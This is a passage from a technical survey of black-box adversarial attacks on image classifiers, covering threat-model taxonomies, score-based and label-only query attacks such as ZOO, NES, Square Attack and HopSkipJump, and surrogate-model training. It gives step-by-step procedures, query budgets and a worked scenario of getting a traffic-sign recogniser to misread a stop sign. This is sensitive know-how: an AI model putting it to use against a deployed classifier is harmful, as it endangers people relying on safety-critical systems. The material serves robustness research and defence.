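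If the third collection lacks the class the attacker wants, the attacker needs a different attack. A paper that reports success with "partial training data" may have tested any of these attackers, and results for the first are weak evidence of how well the third would do.

### How much data is enough

Suya and colleagues call auxiliary data sufficient if the attacker can train a decent model on it. They suggest that an attacker might require the surrogate's accuracy to be within some distance of the target's, but they don't specify the distance. If the sign recogniser is 98 percent accurate and a surrogate trained on the 800 images reaches 85 percent, the images are sufficient when the allowed gap is 15 points but not when it is 5. Few papers test how an attack's performance changes with the amount of data, so there is little evidence for choosing one threshold over another.

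An attacker with too little data can still use it, for example to compute simple statistics or train a shallow model. Queries can also add to the data by labeling images the attacker had no labels for, so the taxonomy counts only the data held at the start. However, making up for missing data can take many queries. Suya and colleagues report that DisGUIDE, which copies a model without any starting data, needed at least 4 million queries for classifiers of small photographs. At 1,000 queries a day, that would take about eleven years.

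### Pretrained models and shared architectures

An attacker who downloads a pretrained model can read its weights and compute gradients on it without having to train a model. The attacker benefits from the model's training data without seeing them, so Suya and colleagues record an attacker who has only a pretrained model as having no data. But they set the quality level by how closely the model's training data match the target's. Pretrained models are common for ordinary photographs but may be unavailable in other fields, particularly security-critical ones.

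Their grid has no dimension for architecture, which by definition a black-box attacker doesn't know. But Liu, Li and colleagues observe that in much of the black-box literature, the attacker knows the target's architecture and uses it for local models. An attacker may also choose the same architecture by chance, since many companies start from the same few published networks.

The scheme in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) does include architecture. It has eight cases, based on whether the attacker and victim share a dataset source, a model architecture and a balance between classes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) assumes matching class balance and keeps four of them, noting that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution. Both papers label the case where everything matches as white-box. That label overstates the access of the sign-service customer, who might unknowingly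 choose the same architecture as the company and would still not have the weights.

Some evidence suggests that architecture deserves its own dimension. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested how adversarial examples transferred between 60 detectors of faked images, covering all 3,540 ordered pairs. Transfer increased when two detectors shared a backbone (the main body of the network) and when they shared training or pretraining data. The most important factor was an identical backbone for one attack method and shared data for another.

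### Where the 164 attacks fall

Attackers who can query the model get one of three kinds of answer, and those who can't query it form a fourth case. Combining these four cases with three levels of overlap and two amounts of data gives a grid of 24 cells. The table counts the works on attacks published up to 2023 that Suya and colleagues list in each cell. A few works appear in more than one cell.

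| Overlap with target's data | Amount of data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Insufficient or none | 14 | 22 | 1 | 27 |
| None | Sufficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | Insufficient or none | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | Sufficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | Insufficient or none | 60 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Complete | Sufficient | 16 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

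Half of the cells are empty. In the largest, 58 of the 60 works use a pretrained model and no data, although the cell's labels suggest attackers with a little very good data. The "complete overlap" label refers to the images on which someone else trained that model. The next two largest cells, with 27 and 22 works, contain attackers who rely on queries alone. They are in the "none" row because the taxonomy must assign a row even to attackers without data.

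The sign-service customer can make queries, sees the top five scores and has 800 images from the target's own training set. The top-k column contains no attack for this combination, whether or not 800 images are sufficient. The customer can still use an attack from another column, for instance by ignoring the scores and using only the label.

All eight cells with sufficient data and less than complete overlap are empty too. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic situation, since anyone can collect many roughly similar images from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private data. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier could use ImageNet.

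They suspect these cells are empty partly for technical reasons. Methods that need closely matching data are hard to adapt, because a surrogate whose classes differ from the target model's gives the attacker no direct way to aim for a chosen class. Success can also fall sharply without overlap. Methods that need no data still work, but nobody knows how much the extra data should improve them, so it is hard to tell whether a new attack for one of these cells is any good.

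Part of the gap also comes from how the grid classifies pretrained models. An attacker who trains a network on a million unrelated photographs goes in an empty cell, but one who downloads the same network goes with the 14 works in the top row, even if both then carry out the same attack. The open problem is therefore narrower than filling eight empty cells. We need to find out what an attacker can do with a large, loosely related collection that they couldn't do with a downloaded model.

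### When more information gives a worse result

Suya and colleagues tested one of the neglected settings by running targeted attacks, with a limit of 100,000 queries, against a classifier that returned only its top label and that label's score. The only attack in their survey designed for top-k answers was a version of NES, a method Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018 that estimates gradients from scores.

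As a stronger competitor, they adapted the Square Attack, which adds random blocks of noise and keeps those that help. The original version watches the target class's score rise, but here that score is invisible at the start because the target class isn't the top label. The adapted attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start from an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class, so that its score is visible.
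2. Try changes that keep the target class on the list, using the score to judge whether it is secure enough to move the image closer to the original.
3. If ten iterations in a row bring the image no closer, halve the threshold that decides when to attempt a move.

The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat the adapted attack over most of the range. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20 percent of images, while attacks with access to all scores succeeded on almost all of them. Suya and colleagues compare that 20 percent with a rate of over 30 percent for their adapted attack, so it may have been ahead of SignFlip at that point.

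A top-1 score cannot actually make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it and run SignFlip. If S*(Q) is the success rate of the best possible attack with Q queries, then

S*_label(Q) ≤ S*_top-k(Q) ≤ S*_all(Q).

An experiment measures one attack, so it gives only a lower bound on S*. If SignFlip succeeds on 40 percent of images and a top-1 attack on 35 percent, the estimate of S* for an attacker who sees the top score, and who can also run SignFlip, should be at least 40 percent. The lower figure shows that the top-1 attack doesn't make full use of the information available to it.

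The same caution applies to a company deciding how much to reveal, which could misread SignFlip's lead as evidence that adding a score to each label is harmless. The gap between 20 percent and nearly 100 percent suggests that withholding scores makes attacks much harder, but the gap may narrow as label-only methods improve. For comparisons between attacks, Suya and colleagues recommend letting older attacks use any extra knowledge a new one assumes.

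### Newer work on the empty cells

Researchers continue to study threat models that many papers already cover. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) considers an attacker who has full access to a surrogate model but cannot query the target, and calls this the "standard black-box transfer setting".

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the empty cells. Its attacker can query the target, for scores or only for labels, and has a pretrained reference model whose architecture and training distribution differ from the target's. The attacker also has auxiliary images, which may number as few as 1,000 and can come from a different field, such as photographs of faces for an attack on a classifier of bird species.

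The attacker computes gradients for the auxiliary images on the reference model, giving extra weight to the pixels that most influenced the model's decisions. The attacker then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on these gradients. During the attack, the attacker draws random vectors in the compressed space, uses the autoencoder to expand them into full-size changes to the image, and tests those changes on the target. This narrows the search from every possible direction to those that influenced the reference model's decisions.

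Liu, Shi and colleagues justify the smaller search with a linear approximation. Close to a given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear function with one slope vector per class. The smallest change δ that makes class k overtake the true class y is then

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) w,

where m is the lead of y over k and w is the difference between their slope vectors. Every such change lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes. For the sign recogniser, that means at most 43 dimensions out of 3,072. The useful space varies from image to image, though, and the attacker can't compute it for the target. Whether an autoencoder trained on other images and another model finds a good substitute is a matter for experiment.

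In one test, the method reduced the median L2 change that HopSkipJump, an established label-only attack, needed on an ImageNet classifier from 1.63 to 1.07. The share of images that withstood changes of size 2 fell from 39 to 20 percent. But the 9,000 auxiliary images in that test also came from ImageNet, so this result belongs in the row for complete overlap. Liu, Shi and colleagues used the same images to attack bird and car classifiers, where the match is looser. Some of those classifiers had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which restores part of the overlap, so they also trained versions from scratch. They report that the method still works when the auxiliary data and reference model differ substantially from the target's.

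The amount of data is again hard to classify. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 9,000 images is about nine per class, far too few to train a good classifier but enough to train the autoencoder. None of these attackers has a very large collection of partly similar images. The score-based tests used Bandits, an attack designed for all scores, so they add nothing to the sign-service customer's top-k column, which still has little in it.

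## Finding an adversarial example through queries alone

An attacker with no images, surrogate or pretrained model can still find an adversarial example by querying the target. The attacker submits an altered image, uses the output to judge whether the change helped, and chooses the next image accordingly. The attack ends when the target returns a wrong label, so the attacker knows that the adversarial example works. The drawback is the number of queries, which ranges from a few dozen to several million in published experiments. The lowest counts are from experiments where the attacker sees scores and accepts any wrong label.

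### The margin loss

An attacker who sees scores needs a single number that shows how close an image is to being misread. The usual choice is the margin loss, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define as the score of the true class minus the best score among the other classes:

L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum over all classes k ≠ y.

In the stop-sign example, L starts at 0.84. If the attacker finds an altered image that scores 0.41 for "stop" and 0.44 for "give way", then L = −0.03 and the network returns the wrong label. An untargeted attack therefore succeeds once it drives L below zero within the perturbation budget. For a targeted attack, the loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. Biggio and Roli maximise both differences with the sign reversed.

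The margin loss keeps the attack directed at the nearest wrong class, because the maximum switches to another class as soon as that class becomes the runner-up. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) contrasts this with cross-entropy, which depends only on the true class's score. An attacker who uses cross-entropy lowers the score for "stop" without favouring any replacement, and the search can drift between classes.

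Raw scores are a poor guide when one class has nearly all of the total. In one attack from *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the network initially gave a photograph a score of 97.0 percent for "bagel" and 0.0006 percent for the target class, "grand piano". If the piano's score rises tenfold, the raw difference falls by only 0.00005, but the difference between the natural logarithms of the two scores falls from 12.0 to 9.7, a much clearer change. *ZOO* therefore uses logarithms in its loss. Success still means a loss below zero, because taking logarithms does not change which score is higher.

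### Measuring the slope one pixel value at a time

Someone who has the weights can compute the gradient of L exactly and then change every pixel value in the direction that lowers it. A black-box attacker can estimate the same gradient from scores. Let eᵢ be the change that adds 1 to pixel value i and leaves the rest alone, let h be a small number, and let gᵢ be the slope of L with respect to that value. If L is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

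L(x + h eᵢ) = L(x) + h gᵢ + ½h² Lᵢᵢ + terms of order h³,

L(x − h eᵢ) = L(x) − h gᵢ + ½h² Lᵢᵢ + terms of order h³,

where Lᵢᵢ is the curvature. Subtracting the second line from the first removes both L(x) and the curvature, which leaves

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

with an error of order h². This is the symmetric finite difference that ZOO uses. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", meaning optimisation that uses a function's values and not its derivatives.

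Each slope takes two queries. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so one estimate of the gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. One-sided differences, which compare L(x + h eᵢ) with L(x), reduce this to 150,529 queries per estimate because every slope shares the same L(x), but their error is of order h. Even the small traffic-sign image needs 6,144 queries for one symmetric estimate, which is more than six days' allowance for the customer of the sign service.

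Chen and colleagues estimate the slopes for only 128 randomly chosen pixel values at a time, using 256 queries, then change those values and repeat. For ImageNet they also search over a noise image of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to fit the photograph, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. If that is too coarse, they move to a finer noise image and concentrate on the regions where the pixels have changed most.

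On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, ZOO succeeded on every image in the untargeted test. Its average L2 change was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for a strong white-box attack. It also fooled the network Inception-v3 on 88.9 percent of 150 ImageNet photographs, with an average change of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. ZOO was limited in that test to 1,500 rounds of 256 queries, or about 384,000 queries per photograph. Getting the bagel photograph classified as a grand piano took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, which would take a customer with 1,000 queries a day more than ten years.

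These counts also show why the number of iterations a paper reports may differ from the number of queries its attack makes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) makes the same point about score-based attacks in general.

ZOO used h = 0.0001, but pixel values in an 8-bit image file move in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If a customer uploaded the altered image in this format, rounding would remove the change. The customer would need either a service that accepts finer values or a larger h, which would make the slope estimate less accurate.

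### Random directions

ZOO's designers note that an attack rarely needs an accurate gradient, since some successful white-box attacks use only the sign of each slope. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, take this further by changing all the pixel values at once in random directions. Their method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws n random vectors uᵢ, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

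ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Here σ is a small step and F is whatever the attacker wants to change, such as the margin loss or the target class's score. The bracket divided by 2σ is approximately uᵢ · g, the slope of F in the direction uᵢ. Multiplying by uᵢ turns this number into a vector, so directions with a steep slope count for more. Over many random draws, (uᵢ · g)uᵢ averages to g because the entries of uᵢ are independent and each has variance 1.

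Take an image with only two pixel values, both 0.50, and a margin loss of 0.24. The true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (4, −2). With σ = 0.01 and two random directions, the attacker makes four queries:

| Direction u | L(x + σu) | L(x − σu) | Estimated slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.284 | 0.196 | 4.4 | (3.52, −2.64) |
| (−0.4, 1.2) | 0.200 | 0.280 | −4.0 | (1.60, −4.80) |

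The average of the last column is (2.56, −3.72). This is about 29 degrees from the true gradient, but both signs are correct. Ilyas and colleagues use only the signs, so the attacker lowers the first value by a fixed step, say 0.03, and raises the second by the same amount. At (0.47, 0.53), the margin loss is 0.24 − 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. If the next estimate has the same signs and the perturbation budget is 0.05, the attacker steps again and clips to (0.45, 0.55). The loss there is −0.06, so the label has flipped.

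In two dimensions this saves no queries, since four would also have given both slopes exactly. It saves queries when an image has far more pixel values than the attacker has queries. For a linear function of d values, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from n directions is about √(n / (n + d)). Inception-v3 takes 268,203 values, so 25 directions give a cosine of only 0.01, barely better than a guess. But the errors in successive estimates partly cancel, so if the gradient stayed the same throughout the attack, 5,775 directions, or 11,550 queries, would raise the cosine to about 0.15.

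A cosine of 0.15 can be enough because the perturbation budget is large. A change of 0.05 to each of the 268,203 values has an L2 size of 25.9, and 15 percent of that is 3.9. The white-box attack in the ZOO comparison needed an average L2 change of only 0.37 for an untargeted error on the same network. A targeted error needs a larger change, and real networks are not linear, but the calculation shows how an attacker can succeed with a very rough estimate of the gradient.

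Other ways of reducing the number of unknowns need extra information. Bhagoji and colleagues, also in 2018, used the principal components of a set of images, which are the directions in which the images vary most. The attacker measures slopes along these few directions instead of every pixel value, but must already have suitable images.

### Three restricted settings

Ilyas and colleagues define three settings that are closer to commercial services than unlimited access to every score:

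- query-limited: the attacker sees all scores but can make only a limited number of queries;
- partial-information: the attacker sees scores for the top k classes only;
- label-only: the attacker sees the top k labels in order, without scores.

In the query-limited setting, the attacker runs NES as described. With only partial information, the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class so that the target's score is visible. The attacker then alternates between moving this photograph as close to the original image as possible while keeping the target class on the list, and taking NES steps to raise the target's score.

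When the model returns only labels, Ilyas and colleagues construct a substitute for the missing score. If it returns just the top label (k = 1), the attacker makes 50 copies of the current image, adds small random noise to each, and counts how many are still classified as the target. If 35 are, the substitute score is 0.70. An image well inside the target class's region keeps its label under noise, while one near the edge often loses it, so the score changes gradually even though each query returns only a label.

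All three attacks were tested on Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target classes and an L∞ budget of 0.05. The partial-information attacker saw only the top label and its score, and the label-only attacker saw only the label.

| Setting | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | 100 | 90% | about 2.7 million |

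The last attack needed about 54 times as many queries as the one before, mostly because each substitute score takes 50 queries, while a real score takes one. At the price that Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial image classifier in 2018, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the median number of queries for the three attacks would have cost about $28, $119 and $6,500.

Ilyas and colleagues say that NES uses 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods such as ZOO. They acknowledge that they did not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises the L2 size of the change while their attack works within a fixed L∞ limit. NES probably needs fewer queries, but how many fewer is uncertain.

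They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that has thousands of labels but does not publish a list of them. It returned a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that did not add up to 1. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they used the partial-information attack to produce an image that looks like a group of skiers but was labelled "dog" by the service with a score of 91 percent. The service had not returned "dog" as a label for the original skiing photograph.

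Ilyas and colleagues say this was the first targeted attack on that service, but it is a single example with an L∞ budget of 0.1, twice that of their ImageNet tests. They give no success rate or query count. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates from their material that the attack took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. The example shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial classifier was possible in 2017, but it is little evidence of how often one would have worked.

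### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also keep random changes that help, without estimating the gradient. SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, adds a small step in that direction, and tries subtracting the step if adding it doesn't help. The attack takes fewer than 20 lines of code and also worked on Google Cloud Vision.

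Andriushchenko and colleagues point out two weaknesses of SimBA. Each step is small, so the attacker uses only a little of the perturbation budget at a time, and later steps can't undo a poor one because they are perpendicular to it. Their own method, the Square Attack, uses almost the whole budget from the first query and can overwrite earlier changes. The L∞ version proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
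2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick a random sign and set every value in the square to the original plus or minus ε.
3. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1, query the target, and keep the square only if the margin loss has fallen.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller according to a fixed schedule, until the label flips or the queries run out.

For a 32 by 32 image, squares that cover 5 percent of the area are 7 pixels wide. With 10,000 queries available, the attacker halves the area eight times, at fixed points between the 10th query and the 8,000th, so the last squares are one pixel wide. The smaller squares refine the coarse progress made by the large ones.

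These choices rely on two observations about image classifiers. Successful L∞ changes usually move almost every value by the full ε, so a search that only considers +ε and −ε loses little. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are particularly sensitive to thin stripes and blocks of uniform colour. The attacker can therefore use general knowledge about such networks without knowing the weights of this one.

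Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero if the function is smooth and the random updates meet certain conditions. One of these conditions does not directly hold for the L∞ Square Attack, so they give the guarantee only for a variant of it. Such a point also need not be an adversarial example, and the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. In untargeted tests on ImageNet, the L∞ Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous L∞ attack.

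The Square Attack also gets past some defences that stop gradient estimates. If a network's scores barely respond to tiny changes, the two scores in a finite difference are almost equal and the estimated slope is close to zero. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a network look robust when larger changes still fool it. The Square Attack changes a value by as much as 2ε at once, so it does not depend on the slope at a single point. With ε = 8/255, its changes are whole steps in an 8-bit file, so rounding does not affect them.

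### Following the boundary with labels only

A random square placed on a correctly classified photograph tells a label-only attacker almost nothing, because the answer is nearly always the same label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solve this by working backwards. In their Boundary Attack, the attacker starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and brings it closer to the original:

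1. For an untargeted attack, draw random noise until the network gives it a label other than the true one. For a targeted attack, take any image that the network assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance from the original image the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise return to the previous one.
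5. Repeat until further steps bring no progress.

The attacker uses the query results to set the step sizes. When the image is close to the decision boundary and the random steps are small enough, the boundary looks nearly flat, and about half the steps should keep the wrong label. A much lower share means the steps are too large.

The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for one white-box attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for another. But it used 1.2 million queries per image on average to reach its final result, while the white-box attack with the larger change used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes through the network. An attacker who only needs a change too small to notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, a photograph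 of a Dalmatian had been altered to look clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the highest-scoring name each model returned. They show five successful examples for each. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and most of the changes had a mean squared size between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which left slight visible noise in some images.

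Attacks that use only the network's labels can also get around gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a network's scores around each image, had appeared to stop gradient-based attacks. On a distilled network for handwritten digits, a simple white-box attack failed completely. The Boundary Attack still found changes of nearly the same size as on an ordinary network, because distillation had hidden the gradients but hardly moved the decision boundary.

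### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that restores the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those failures as well. Let φ(x) be +1 if the network misclassifies x in the way the attacker wants, and −1 if it does not. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker draws B random directions u_b of length 1 and computes

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

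where δ is a small distance. A direction that leads to the wrong label counts as it is, and one that leads back to the correct label counts in reverse. The average points away from the correctly classified side.

Take the two-pixel example again, at a point where the margin loss is exactly zero. The loss falls fastest in the direction (−4, 2). Suppose the attacker tries four directions:

| Direction u | Answer φ | φ × u |
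|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.28, 0.96) | +1 | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | +1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) |

The average is (−0.67, 0.19), about 11 degrees from the true direction. The attacker can therefore estimate how the boundary is tilted from answers that each reveal only which side of it a point lies on.

The attacker can get a useful mix of answers only near the boundary, since everywhere else they are nearly all the same. Each round of HopSkipJump therefore begins by finding it:

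1. Blend the current adversarial image with the original and query the midpoint. Keep whichever half of the line still contains the boundary, and repeat until the remaining interval is very short.
2. Estimate the direction v from random probes, using about 100√t of them in round t.
3. Step in that direction. The first step to try is the distance from the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new image still gets the wrong label.
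4. Return to step 1 with the new image.

Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer from each φ before computing the direction, which reduces random error when the point is slightly off the boundary. The binary search in step 1 needs few queries because each one halves the interval. With their settings for the L2 version, it takes about 18 queries for a 32 by 32 image and 26 for a 224 by 224 image. The probes use most of the queries, and 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds on a small image.

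Their results give the median L∞ distance between the original and the adversarial image after a fixed number of queries. Both networks are ResNets, and each cell lists HopSkipJump first and the Boundary Attack second.

| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.023 / 0.127 | 0.008 / 0.105 | 0.005 / 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.134 / 0.379 | 0.028 / 0.289 | 0.010 / 0.038 |
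| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.057 / 0.262 | 0.017 / 0.234 | 0.007 / 0.030 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.329 / 0.615 | 0.219 / 0.596 | 0.091 / 0.326 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 (0.031) for more than half the images after 1,000 queries in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts, and after 5,000 in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the label. On ImageNet, the median distance from the original in targeted attacks was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries. A targeted attack starts from an image of something else, which must be changed a great deal to get close to the original. Chen and colleagues note that a badly chosen starting image can leave the search stuck far from the original.

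### Why labels suffice but cost more

Predicted labels are enough to find an adversarial example because they determine the decision boundary, and the example only has to be on the wrong side of it. An attacker with enough queries can locate the boundary along any line as precisely as needed.

Near a boundary that is almost flat, an attacker who sees only ±1 answers needs only about π/2, or 1.6, times as many probes to estimate the boundary's tilt as accurately as an attacker who sees exact scores and uses one-sided differences. This ratio holds when the image has many more pixel values than the attacker has queries. The loss of detail in each answer therefore can't explain a gap of thousands of queries.

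Label-only attacks need more queries mainly because they have to work at the boundary. A score-based attacker can measure slopes at the original photograph and use the whole perturbation budget at once. A label-only attacker starts at a distant point, where the boundary may tilt quite differently from the part nearest the original, so it has to move a little, then find and measure the boundary again.

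In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the label-only HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to bring the median L∞ distance on ResNet-50 down to 0.057. In recent tests on Inception-v3, the score-based Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries with a budget of 0.05. The networks and images differ, so the ratio of about 30 is only approximate. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a similar gap, with dozens of queries for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones.

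HopSkipJump's probes can also be too small for an 8-bit image file to record. For a 32 by 32 image at an L2 distance of 1 from the original, they have a length of about 0.0003 spread over 3,072 values, so each value changes by far less than one 8-bit step. An attacker who can only upload ordinary image files would have to use much larger probes, and the published query counts may not apply.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

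Comparisons between the Square Attack and newer methods now give the lowest query counts for score-based attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA and tests it against the Square Attack and SimBA. All the attacks are untargeted and use the network's class probabilities, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The query counts include only successful attacks.

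| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
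| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA adapts reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. The reward here is the logarithm of the highest wrong-class score minus the logarithm of the true class's score. This is the margin loss with its sign reversed and each score replaced by its logarithm. The attacker keeps a separate normal distribution for each pixel value and draws a complete perturbation from these distributions for each query. After each query, the attacker trains a very small network, the critic, on all the answers so far to predict the reward of any perturbation. The attacker then adjusts the distributions towards perturbations with a high predicted reward.

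The attacker replaces some queries with local computation, updating the critic 40 times and the distributions 120 times between one query and the next. The critic resembles a surrogate model, but it describes the target's behaviour around a single image, and the attacker starts a new one for each image. Without logarithms, the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579.

RIBA's advantage depends on the target model. It had the lowest median query count on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The Square Attack had the lower average on ViT-B/16, and both the lower median and the lower average on Inception-v3. Krone and colleagues think that the Square Attack's initial stripes suit convolutional networks, which would explain why its median was 31 queries on Inception-v3 but 102 on ViT-B/16. On the hardest 5 percent of images for Inception-v3, RIBA had a median of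 1,484 queries, compared with 2,442 for the Square Attack, so RIBA seems to do better where the stripes fail.

The CIFAR-10 result may somewhat overstate RIBA's advantage, because Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the combination on which it beats the Square Attack most clearly. They ran the competing attacks with the settings their designers suggested. They kept nearly all of RIBA's settings for ImageNet, so the mixed results there are a fairer test.

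RIBA can also submit several perturbations at once. Sending eight per call reduced the average number of calls on CIFAR-10 from 107 to 24, but 24 calls of eight images make 192 queries. This helps an attacker who is short of time, but not one who pays for each image or has a daily limit.

Newer attacks still use older estimators. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six score-based methods, including NES, SimBA and the Square Attack, to guide a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. At each query, the attacker targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

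When the model returns only labels, a current line of work searches over rays from the original image. The attacker uses binary search to find how far the image must move in a given direction before its label changes, then looks for the direction with the shortest distance. This distance varies continuously, so the attacker can estimate how it changes with direction and use methods designed for models that return scores. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a faster version, ARS-OPT, and reports better query efficiency on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than 13 earlier attacks. A variant also uses surrogate models to improve its estimates.

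The CIFAR-10 figures match the traffic-sign service most closely because its images are the same size. If they carried over, a customer who accepted any wrong label could get a typical stop sign misclassified well within a day using RIBA or the Square Attack, both of which need only the two highest scores. With labels alone, HopSkipJump would take about five days to get the label "speed limit", if the service accepted sufficiently precise images. Signs may be easier or harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs, and a company could train its recogniser to resist adversarial changes.

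Krone and colleagues tested RIBA on one network trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary photographs. With a budget of 8/255, RIBA fooled the network on 18 of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, using a median of 414 queries per successful attack. A standard white-box attack with up to 10,000 gradient steps also succeeded on 18 percent, so having the gradient gave the attacker no measurable advantage on this network.

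## Building a surrogate model from partial training data

The query attacks described so far need new queries for every image. An attacker with some data can instead use queries only to train a surrogate model, then use the surrogate's gradients to alter any number of images. Images that fool the surrogate often fool the target too, which is called transfer, because networks trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

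The customer of the sign service has only 800 images, and so must either obtain more labelled images or find a surrogate model that can be trained on very few.

### Using the target to label new images

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, obtained more labelled images by making new ones and having the target label them. Their attacker sees only labels and begins with a small set of images, S₀. The attacker also picks an architecture for the surrogate F that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images. Each round has three steps:

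1. Query the target for the label of every image in the current set Sᵣ that doesn't have one yet.
2. Train F from scratch on the labelled set.
3. Make one new image from each image in the set, and add the new images to it.

The new images are based on the surrogate's Jacobian, J_F(x), a table showing how fast each class score changes with each pixel value. For the sign recogniser it would have 43 rows and 3,072 columns. The attacker takes the row for the label C(x) that the target gave the image, keeps only the signs of its entries, and moves every pixel value by a fixed step λ:

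Sᵣ₊₁ = { x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[C(x)]) : x ∈ Sᵣ } ∪ Sᵣ.

For example, the target might label an image with only two pixel values, (0.50, 0.50), as "stop". If the surrogate's slopes for "stop" are 1.2 and −0.4 and λ is 0.1, the new image is (0.60, 0.40). The new images don't have to look natural, because the attacker only wants to know how the target labels them. Papernot and colleagues also tried making new images by adding random noise, but the surrogates trained on these failed to learn from the target's labels.

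With a positive λ, the step raises the surrogate's score for the label the image already has. Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds made the surrogate a better copy. After nine rounds, it agreed with a digit-reading network on 89 percent of test images, compared with 78 percent without the reversals. They explain that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the valid range, so the values have to be clipped. Reversed steps may also help because they lower the label's score and so move the image towards the decision boundary.

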